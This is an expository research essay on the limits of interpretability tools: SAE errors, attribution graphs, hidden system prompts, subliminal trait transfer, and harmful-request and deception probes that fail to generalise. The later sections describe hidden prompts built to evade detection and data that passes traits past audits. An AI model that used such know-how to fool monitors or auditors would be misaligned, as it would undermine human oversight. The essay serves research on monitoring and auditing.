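Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this by taking steps of the same length in more realistic directions. Some steps followed the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the text. Others followed the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for fully random steps, but the realistic steps did much more damage, generally close to that of the SAE. At layer 6, the SAEs changed the predictions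 about as much as steps between the matched random vectors. The comparison varied considerably at other layers, and they don't explain why.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the same conclusion with a test that moves one activation step by step towards another and records where the model's response changes most sharply. This happened at around step 41 when the target was a real activation, at nearly the same step when it was an SAE's reconstruction of one, and at around step 52 when it was a random vector. Reconstructions therefore behave mostly like real activations, with a small systematic shift that suggests some information was lost.

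The SAE's error thus looks like an ordinary error of its size, but even an ordinary error of that size can substantially worsen the model's predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-4, with a 16-million-latent SAE inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. SAE builders often report the share of the loss they recover relative to deleting the activation, which makes the error look less serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's loss is 3, that it rises to 11 when the activation is set to zero, and that it is 3.8 with the SAE's output. The SAE has then recovered 90% of the loss, although going from 3 to 3.8 could undo a great deal of training.

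A 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, reports an extreme case. In a middle layer of Pythia-410M, an SAE with eight active latents explained 96% of the variance, yet replacing the activations with its output raised the model's loss by 76.5%. The error was on average 58% as long as the activation, which is compatible with the 96% figure only if the SAE reconstructs the longest activations, which supply most of the variance, much better than ordinary ones. The variance in that layer also lies almost entirely along one direction, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction accurately will score well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

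Much of the damage reported in the log came from too little training. Each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. Training one for a smaller Pythia model on 50 million tokens instead cut the rise in loss from 66% to 33%, but raised the explained variance only from 81% to 86%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Still, a defender of SAEs can fairly say that the worst numbers describe undertrained SAEs, though the explained variance alone wouldn't have shown how undertrained they were.

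Another response is to train end-to-end SAEs, which Lee and Heimersheim also examined. These minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. The divergence stays low despite a large reconstruction error. But the altered model may reach the same predictions through different computations in its later layers, so a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the SAE preserves the original computation either. One variant therefore also penalises errors in the activations of later layers.

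### "This circuit explains the output"

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method for mapping a circuit for a single prompt. It uses a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. Both have sparse latents, but the transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the MLP blocks, and each latent can contribute to the prediction for its own layer and all later layers. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLP blocks with these predictions gave the same next token as the original model on about half of the test prompts.

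To study one prompt, they correct this replacement. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The corrected version matches the original output exactly, but it would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the corrections would then supply the entire MLP output.

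The corrections appear as error nodes in the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph. The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the candidate output tokens, and each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an output back to an error node can go no further, even though the network computed the node's vector from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call the mechanisms hidden this way "dark matter", in the reconstruction sense.

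They also measure how much of the graph's influence passes through error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ be the resulting matrix, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding up paths of every length gives

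$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

The entry of $B$ for an output and an earlier node is the total influence of that node on the output.

Suppose an output receives 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and the latent receives 70% from a token and 30% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$, and the two error nodes' combined influence is $0.2+0.8\times0.3=0.44$. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens, so here it is 0.56. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes, and here it is about 0.76.

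Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder on one example prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of this drop. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If errors make up a fifth of the input at every step, the traceable share of the influence is $0.8^{2.3}\approx0.60$ over the shorter path and $0.8^{3.7}\approx0.44$ over the longer one.

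The replacement score uses absolute values, so an error node that suppresses a token counts as much as one that promotes it, and a score of 0.61 does not mean that the graph accounts for 61% of the output's probability. The score also doesn't show where in the graph the errors are. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to its cause in the request.

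Some gaps never appear as error nodes, because the method takes the attention patterns as given, so even a graph with no error nodes could be incomplete. When asked in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph attributes this to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the main step to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced this step only in part, by looking for the relevant latents by hand.

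Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They tentatively estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they present are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Lindsey and colleagues defend their graphs as hypotheses, which they test in the original model. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these latents and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Error nodes cannot undermine this result, because the experiment ran on the original model. The result is good evidence that the Texas step matters, but it doesn't rule out other routes to the answer, and they also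 found a shortcut operating alongside this one.

Such tests are less reassuring for longer chains. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. Some divergence is expected because the graph holds every error node fixed, but in the original model the errors would change with everything before them.

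Partial graphs can still be useful for some purposes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* describes a classifier trained on structural properties of attribution graphs for single reasoning steps. The classifier could predict which steps contained mistakes, although the patterns that indicated a mistake differed between kinds of task. Such predictions only require the visible part of the graph to differ between good and bad steps, but explaining a mistake may require the missing part as well.

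The preliminary study *What is the functional role of SAE errors* suggests that the missing part can be central. It concerns Google's Gemma 2 2B and phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model must choose a plural verb. The researchers used an older method, in which a circuit is a selection of SAE latents and error nodes. They tested each circuit $C$ by setting everything outside it to its average value and computing

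$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ measures the preference for the correct verb form, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

A circuit of about 1,000 nodes scored 0.83. This score is an average of ratios, and it was distorted by prompts where the full model gave the two verbs nearly equal probability, which can make the ratio enormous. On prompts where the full model gave one verb a clearly higher probability, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

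Removing the error nodes in the residual stream destroyed the model's performance on the task, and restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers repaired it. One of the most important error nodes, at layer 17, fed directly into a latent for plural subjects at layer 18. The researchers hypothesize that the errors carry features the network is still building over several layers, which any single layer's SAE can't yet represent. If they are right, an error node may stand for the step that the circuit was supposed to explain. They haven't confirmed this, and the evidence comes from one grammatical task.

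### "No latent was found, so the model does not represent it"

Suppose that a researcher searches a dictionary for a latent that represents deception and finds none. How much she should conclude depends on how likely the dictionary was to contain such a latent if the network does represent deception. Call that probability $d$, and let $p$ be her earlier credence that the network represents it. If she ignores the possibility of false alarms, her credence after the search should be

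$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $d=0.95$, finding nothing lowers her credence to about 5%, but with $d=0.3$ her credence falls only to 41%. Nobody knows $d$ for most concepts, and $d$ is probably often low. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher who wants a latent or small set of latents for a useful concept will more often than not find that none exists.

Sharkey and colleagues offer several explanations for a missing latent. The dictionary may be too small, which is Olah's point about coffee shops. The SAE may also have been trained on the wrong text. They cite Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have them. Sharkey and colleagues call this dependence on training data undesirable in a method that researchers had hoped would find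 a network's basic units of computation.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn different dictionaries if their random starting points differ. One can measure how well the dictionaries agree by matching each direction in the first with its closest counterpart in the second and averaging the cosine similarities. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while this agreement is barely higher than for random dictionaries.

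Longer training increases agreement between dictionaries. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, for a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but agreement between the dictionaries kept rising for more than a thousand epochs. It levelled off at a cosine similarity of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. Until then, a concept missing from one dictionary might well appear in another.

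A concept can also be spread over many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all twelve. They found none. Each latent covered only some of the cases, and the latents seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder might therefore contain more concepts but make general ones harder to find.

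In a related problem called feature absorption, more specific latents respond to some inputs in place of a general latent. For example, a general latent for American cities may respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own latents. A researcher who tests the general latent on New York will see no activity and may conclude that the network has no general concept of an American city.

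Attribution graphs can also miss part of an explanation, because by default they include only active latents. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, and that latents for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about an unknown person, we need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but an ordinary graph of the invented answer leaves them out.

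Their work on rhyming poems shows how hard it is to interpret a missing latent. In about half the poems they investigated, they found latents for the planned rhyme before the model began the line. They say that in the other half, the transcoder may have missed the planned words, or the model may not have planned. The graphs alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

Defenders of SAEs could reasonably reply that the network may not represent the concept the way the researcher does, and that the SAE is working as intended. Sharkey and colleagues list this among their hypotheses. If so, the absence of a latent would show that the researcher's category is not one of the network's. But anyone who argues this needs an estimate of $d$. They could look in the same dictionary for comparable concepts that the network demonstrably uses and count how many have latents. They could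 also look for the missing concept directly in the full activations.

### "Latents are the best handle for detection"

If a latent does represent harmful requests, a company might want to watch it and raise an alarm when it fires. The obvious competitor is a linear probe, which is a set of weights $w$ that a researcher fits to labelled examples so that $w\cdot x$ is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Substituting $x=\hat x+\varepsilon$ gives

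$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\hat x+w\cdot\varepsilon .$$

A detector that works from the SAE's reconstruction has no access to the second term. If whatever distinguishes harmful requests lies in the error, like the third coordinate in the earlier example, only the probe can use it.

The encoder computes latents from $x$, so they can't add information, but they can arrange it more conveniently. Each latent is inactive on most text, and a detector that depends on one or two of them may need few labelled examples. This sometimes works very well. Sharkey and colleagues cite a latent whose activity was more accurate than the official labels of CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. A probe trained on those labels would have been trained on their mistakes too.

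Most useful concepts, though, have no such latent. For example, an SAE trained on pretraining text would be a poor basis for a refusal monitor because it generally has no good latent for refusal. A researcher with labelled conversations can fit a probe to the same activations without a dictionary. When she knows the concept and has good labels, the probe is the natural first choice, and an SAE would need a clear advantage to be worth the extra effort.

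It is less clear how much a detector usually loses by ignoring $\varepsilon$. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* trained linear probes on the error to see whether it contains combinations of simpler features, such as "both A and B", but the results were inconclusive. The linear predictability that Engels and colleagues found doesn't show how much is lost either, because a predictable error may still have nothing to do with the concept being detected.

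Defenders of SAEs can concede most of this and answer that SAEs are for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In one, researchers start with a concept and look for the part of the network that represents it, as they do with a probe. In the other, reverse engineering, they start with the parts and work out what each does. Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in unexpected ways. For example, one small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, and researchers understood this only afterwards. Researchers who hadn't imagined that method would not have collected labelled examples to train a probe for it.

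The poems are an example of such a discovery. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Instead they found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing these latents and activating one for "green" at that point changed the probability of the final word, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

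The missing part of the activation does less harm in discovery than in detection, because an SAE that misses a thousand concepts may still find one that is real and surprising, while a detector that misses its one concept has failed. The discovery still needs checking, since Heap and colleagues found that SAEs also produce readable latents from random networks. Labels can be wrong as well. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one latent indicated that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label by plotting the latent's activity on every sum of two numbers below 100, but there is no such complete list of cases for a concept like deception.

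SAEs and probes also work together. A researcher can find an unexpected concept with an SAE, collect and label examples of it, and then fit a probe to the full activations. The probe will have access to whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, although she might never have thought to train it without the SAE.

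## Which influences of prompts, training and deployment go unrecorded?

To see which influences might never reach an analyst, consider everything that determines a model's reply. Let $x$ be the user's message and $c$ the rest of the context. The network gives each possible reply $y$ the probability

$$p(y\mid c,x;\theta),$$

where the weights $\theta$ are the product of the training data and the training procedure. The deployment layer then picks a reply and may change it before the user sees it.

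An influence can go unrecorded because the analyst never ran the model on the context that mattered, because the weights retain an effect of training but not its source, or because the influence acts outside the network.

### Contexts that nobody ran

In 2022, researchers found that language models scored higher on maths questions when the prompt included "let's think step by step". *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) cites this as a discovery made by trying a new prompt, not by studying weights. If an analyst had recorded activations from one of these models on thousands of maths questions without those words, the recordings would not have shown the effect, because activations exist only for text that the network has processed. Adding the words would have changed the recordings substantially, since they can affect the activations of every token that follows.

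Holtzman and Tan also claim that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. The planned rhymes that surprised Lindsey and colleagues are a counterexample, but finding them also depended on choosing the right context, in this case poems for the model to complete.

A missing system prompt is probably the most common case. The analyst can run the user's message without it and record every activation, but these activations come from a different run than the one that produced the response the user saw.

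### How much a missing prompt can matter

Suppose that a company uses two system prompts equally often. The model refuses 10% of requests under the lenient prompt and 70% under the strict one. Let $Y$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be the system prompt. The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ into the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed and the variation between prompts:

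$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid C)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C]\big).$$

The overall refusal rate is 40%, so the total variance is $0.4\times0.6=0.24$. The variance is $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ under one prompt and $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ under the other, which averages 0.15. Each prompt's refusal rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate, so the variance between prompts is $0.3^2=0.09$. The prompt therefore accounts for $0.09/0.24=37.5\%$ of the variance in refusals.

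An analyst whose record omits the prompt can't calculate this share. She sees a refusal rate of 40% and a variance of 0.24, which a single prompt with a 40% refusal rate would also produce. If she knew about both prompts, she could even calculate the probability that a particular refusal came from the strict prompt, which is $0.7/(0.7+0.1)=87.5\%$.

Like an FVU, the 37.5% is a share of variance, but it concerns outputs rather than activations, and it depends on how often each prompt occurs, not on an SAE. If the company used the strict prompt in only one conversation in ten, the same two refusal rates would give a share of 24%. If the analyst reruns every message without a system prompt, she can't account for the 37.5%, even with a perfect SAE that reconstructs every activation from these runs. She can account for it if the company sends her the prompts, regardless of how good her SAE is.

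An unrecorded prompt can also reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 90% of the messages under the lenient prompt are polite, but only 10% of those under the strict one. Under the lenient prompt, the model refuses 11% of polite messages and 1% of blunt ones. Under the strict prompt, it refuses 79% and 69%. The overall refusal rates are still 10% and 70%, and politeness raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points under either prompt. But in the pooled record, the model refuses about 18% of polite messages and 62% of blunt ones. An analyst might then search the activations for a nonexistent mechanism by which politeness prevents refusals.

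Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that outcomes alone cannot reveal how subgroups behave without information that tells the subgroups apart. For the same reason, the 37.5% measures the effect of the prompt only if both prompts receive similar messages. To measure that effect reliably, the company would have to run the same messages under both prompts.

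### Measurements of prompt sensitivity

The size of the share for a real service depends on its prompts. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of how much outputs change when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews several of these studies. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, though typical gaps are smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. In the Llama 2 chat models, the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion.

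Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Many benchmarks accept only an exact string, so a correct answer that is worded differently counts as wrong. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of models became more stable. The 76-point gap is therefore a poor measure of how much formatting changes the content of a current model's answers.

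*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) used a regression to compare how much the prompt template and the question contribute to the model's score for the next token. The template contributed more in every model tested except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This result also needs caution, because much of the difference could come from the form of the answer. Whatever the question, the next token should be a letter after a template that ends with "Answer: (" and may be a word after one that ends with "The answer is".

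The same variance formula, applied twice, separates meaning from wording. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, took requests about subjects such as health and travel and produced paraphrases by translating each one through a series of languages and back into English. If $I$ is what the user wants, $P$ the wording and $V$ a numerical value for the reply, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(V)=\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[V\mid I]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[V\mid P]\mid I)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(V\mid P)\big].$$

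The three terms are the variation due to intent, the variation due to wording, and the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed. In the five Llama and Gemma models studied, intent usually accounted for a larger share of the variation in larger models, but the increases were uneven and often small.

Separating the last two terms requires running each prompt several times. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark that uses a similar decomposition, runs each prompt variant of a question only once, so its figure for prompt sensitivity is an upper bound that also includes run-to-run variation.

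Companies write system prompts to change what a model does, such as which requests it refuses, so in Kunievsky and Evans's terms a different system prompt is closer to a different intent than to a paraphrase. A model completely unaffected by wording could still depend heavily on an unrecorded system prompt, so better scores on paraphrasing tests are no reason to expect that the prompt made little difference.

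### Can the outputs reveal a hidden prompt?

If an analyst could infer the system prompt from the outputs, its absence from her record would matter less. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, using the concept of observability from control theory. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to determine its internal state.

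An ordinary text-only transformer with no hidden prompt is observable. Liu and colleagues treat its memory as a fixed-length window that gains one token and loses the oldest at each step. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, an observer has seen every token in it. An observer who also saw the opening prompt knows the window's contents from the start, and could recompute the activations if she had the weights.

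This argument fails when there is a hidden system prompt, which stays in the context window but never appears in the output. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B a hundred different one-token system prompts, each followed by ordinary sentences as user prompts. They always took the most probable next token and counted how many system prompts produced identical text. Even after 100 tokens of output, the largest group that remained indistinguishable contained about 35% of the system prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama 2, although the activations differed between the prompts in each group.

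A well-chosen question can better distinguish between system prompts. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to tell apart 1,000 possible system prompts for GPT-2, which shrank the largest indistinguishable group to about 1% of them. To make the optimisation possible, they let the prompt consist of arbitrary vectors instead of words, so a chatbot user could not type it.

They also showed that someone can deliberately make a hidden prompt hard to detect. They built system prompts, again from arbitrary vectors, that made the model write the same text as under a harmless prompt for a set number of tokens and then switch to text they had chosen. This took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. Until the switch, an observer with only the text would have seen no sign of the hidden prompt.

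One-token prompts are a limited test, however. A real system prompt may be hundreds of words long and usually changes the output more, which should make it easier to detect. Repeated random sampling would also show differences in probability that are invisible when the model always picks the top token. The results therefore prove that a transcript can fail to determine the hidden prompt, but not how often that happens with current chatbots. An analyst who can't determine the hidden prompt can't recompute the activations behind the transcript, even if she has the weights.

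### Effects in the weights without a source

A prompt can also influence a model that never receives it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with a system prompt instructing it to love cats. They then have the teacher do an unrelated task, such as continuing sequences of numbers, and train a "student" model on the results. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat, even though it was trained only on the teacher's numbers.

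The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. When training could change all the weights freely, the student named the cat 3% of the time. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the original weights fixed and adds a simple correction to each weight matrix. With the simplest correction, of rank 1, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

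Subliminal learning leaves a trace in the student's activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, first measured how the trait prompt shifts the original model's activations $h$ on average. They then measured how training shifts the student's activations $h'$ when both models have a neutral prompt:

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(c_{\text{trait}},x)-h(c_{\text{neutral}},x)\big],$$

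$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(c_{\text{neutral}},x)-h(c_{\text{neutral}},x)\big].$$

The two directions became steadily more similar during training. In a control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1. When Blank and colleagues set the trained student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ back to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared. The teacher's prompt therefore left a measurable trace in a model that never received it, though Blank and colleagues say one direction doesn't explain the whole effect.

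A researcher who has both models can look for such a shift by comparing their internals, a technique called model diffing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trait from the LoRA correction alone. With either method, she learns that training moved the student towards cats, but not that number sequences caused the shift, since training on essays about cats might leave a similar trace.

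An analyst could also miss the effect of training by testing the model in the wrong context, such as with an empty system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. At LoRA rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 98% of their answers under the same system prompt. The rate fell to 13% with an empty prompt, not far above the untrained model's 9%, and to about 1% with Qwen's default prompt.

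Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, because the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this. They found that the peak came from using the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 500,000 examples, the trait also transferred strongly without LoRA. Their conclusion is better supported because it explains both sets of results. It also means that knowing the data is not enough to predict the effect.

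It is less clear how similar the two models must be. Early experiments suggested that the teacher and student must share a base model, and Blank and colleagues found that the directions they measured carry over poorly between models. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer without shared starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. An auditor therefore can't rule out a teacher's influence just because the teacher had a different base model.

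The choice of data can carry a trait even when the teacher writes none of it. In a method called logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, researchers take an existing dataset in which each prompt $q$ has a preferred reply $r^+$ and a rejected reply $r^-$. They score each pair by how much a system prompt $s$ increases the teacher's preference for $r^+$:

$$w=\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid q,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid q,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid q)}{\pi(r^-\mid q)},$$

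where $\pi$ is the probability the teacher gives to a reply. They then train the student on the highest-scoring pairs. With a prompt about loving owls, the student can acquire a preference for owls from replies that other people wrote for other reasons. Here the influence lies in which pairs the researchers kept, so someone who examined each reply separately might find nothing unusual.

### Influences outside the network

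The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the sampler chooses one. Suppose the probabilities are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no". A sampler that always takes the most probable token will choose "yes", while one that picks at random according to the probabilities will choose "no" 40% of the time. The activations behind these probabilities are identical with either sampler. The chosen token becomes part of the context and affects later activations, but why the sampler chose it can't be determined from them.

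Other parts of the deployment layer leave even less evidence. If a filter replaces the final sentence after the model has finished, the activations contain no trace of the change, and an analyst may try to explain a sentence the network never generated. If a router sends the request to a smaller model, she may have a complete recording of the wrong network. Memory and search tools, by contrast, add text to the context, so their influence does reach the activations and is lost only if nobody keeps the text.

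Sampling alone can account for a considerable share of the variation in outputs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance to differences within a model, and warns that a study with one sample per prompt could mistake these differences for an effect of the prompt. In reasoning tasks, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that about a quarter of the variance remained after accounting for the task, question, system, rerun and number of tokens. That quarter shouldn't all be attributed to hidden causes, because it probably includes luck on individual questions. The rerun accounted for only about 1% of the variance, but this figure appears to measure differences in score between whole runs, and luck on individual questions would largely cancel out over a run.

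Repeating a test averages out random variation but not the effect of a fixed setting. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random components, such as the choice of question or prompt variant, from design choices, such as the model, the scoring method and the temperature (which sets how random the sampling is). A thousand runs at one temperature give a precise result for that temperature, but they don't show what the result would be at another.

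### What logging can fix

The gaps in the context and the deployment layer are the easiest to close. A system prompt of 2,000 words takes up about 12 kilobytes, and if many conversations share it, each conversation's record needs only the prompt's version number. An operator can also save retrieved documents as the model received them, the exact model version, the sampler's settings, and the reply before and after filtering. Operators usually don't need to save the activations, because anyone with the weights and the full text can recompute them almost exactly. Activations also take up far more space. In a model with 30 layers and 4,000 numbers per activation, at two bytes each, the residual stream comes to about 240 kilobytes per token.

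The logs may still be hard to obtain. They contain users' messages, which raises privacy concerns, and a company may treat its system prompt as a trade secret. An outside researcher then can't fill a gap that the operator could fill easily. Outside researchers can also lack details of training. Cloud and colleagues found reliable subliminal learning when they trained GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues turned to open ones.

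Even complete training data may not reveal the source of a trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point out that a standard audit of the data would miss the hidden signal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) says that existing methods for finding or suppressing the signal require the auditor to know the trait in advance, a requirement its own method tries to avoid. Hadley and Gultepe found gradients more promising. These show how each example would change the weights, and the gradients from their subliminal data were correlated with the vector they had used to give the teacher its trait. Because the same data can transfer a trait strongly under one training setup and barely under another, Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data also consider how developers will use it.

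A developer could avoid some of this work by recording how the data was produced. In the cat experiments, the trait comes from a short system prompt. If the dataset came with the teacher's name and system prompt, an auditor would know what to look for. For selected data, the auditor would also need the selection rule and the examples the developer rejected. These records aren't always enough, because a teacher can also have a trait from its own training, and the source of that trait may be just as obscure.

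Logs cannot include contexts that nobody has run. If a system prompt can include or omit each of twenty optional instructions, there are more than a million possible combinations, before counting different user messages. Researchers can test only a small sample of these contexts. They can choose it partly from logs of real use, but a rare trigger may not have occurred yet.

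## Where do unrecorded influences mislead an internal analysis?

Researchers measure a network's internals on the prompts and models they have, usually under test conditions. A measurement can be accurate for everything they examined and still support a false conclusion about other prompts, other models or ordinary use, where unrecorded influences differ. Much of the evidence comes from linear probes, which are easy to try on new text.

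### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, using the last layer's activation for the prompt's final token. They tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two others, HarmBench and AdvBench.

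Every prompt in those two collections is harmful, so the probes might only have needed a lower threshold for flagging prompts. The results on Dolly, a second harmless collection, make this unlikely for the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions. Of these, the probe for Llama 3.1 70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench prompts, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. The same reversal occurred in six of the seven models.

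Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by changing only the content of harmful prompts, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless rewrites correctly. When the researchers paraphrased the AdvBench and HarmBench rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

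Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely mainly on phrasing and trigger words. The models may still represent harmfulness. Phrasing and harm occurred together in the training datasets, so a probe could score almost perfectly by using either one.

Wang and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier on counts of words and short word sequences, with no access to activations, and its accuracy on the original collections was mostly above 95%. A near-perfect probe score on those collections is therefore poor evidence that the probe detects harm. Researchers should test the probe on a collection from another source before claiming that it does.

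### Probes for lies

Probes for deception have a similar problem with system prompts. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs factual questions with two system prompts, one for honest answers and one for false ones. Kumar scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

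The probes scored at least 0.998 on held-out questions at every model size. They scored between 0.44 and 0.57 on role-play scenarios, and between 0.15 and 0.75 on a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief.

In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes detected these examples as well as they detected real lies, so they had apparently learned to recognise the deceptive system prompt, or an intention it produced, regardless of whether the answer was false.

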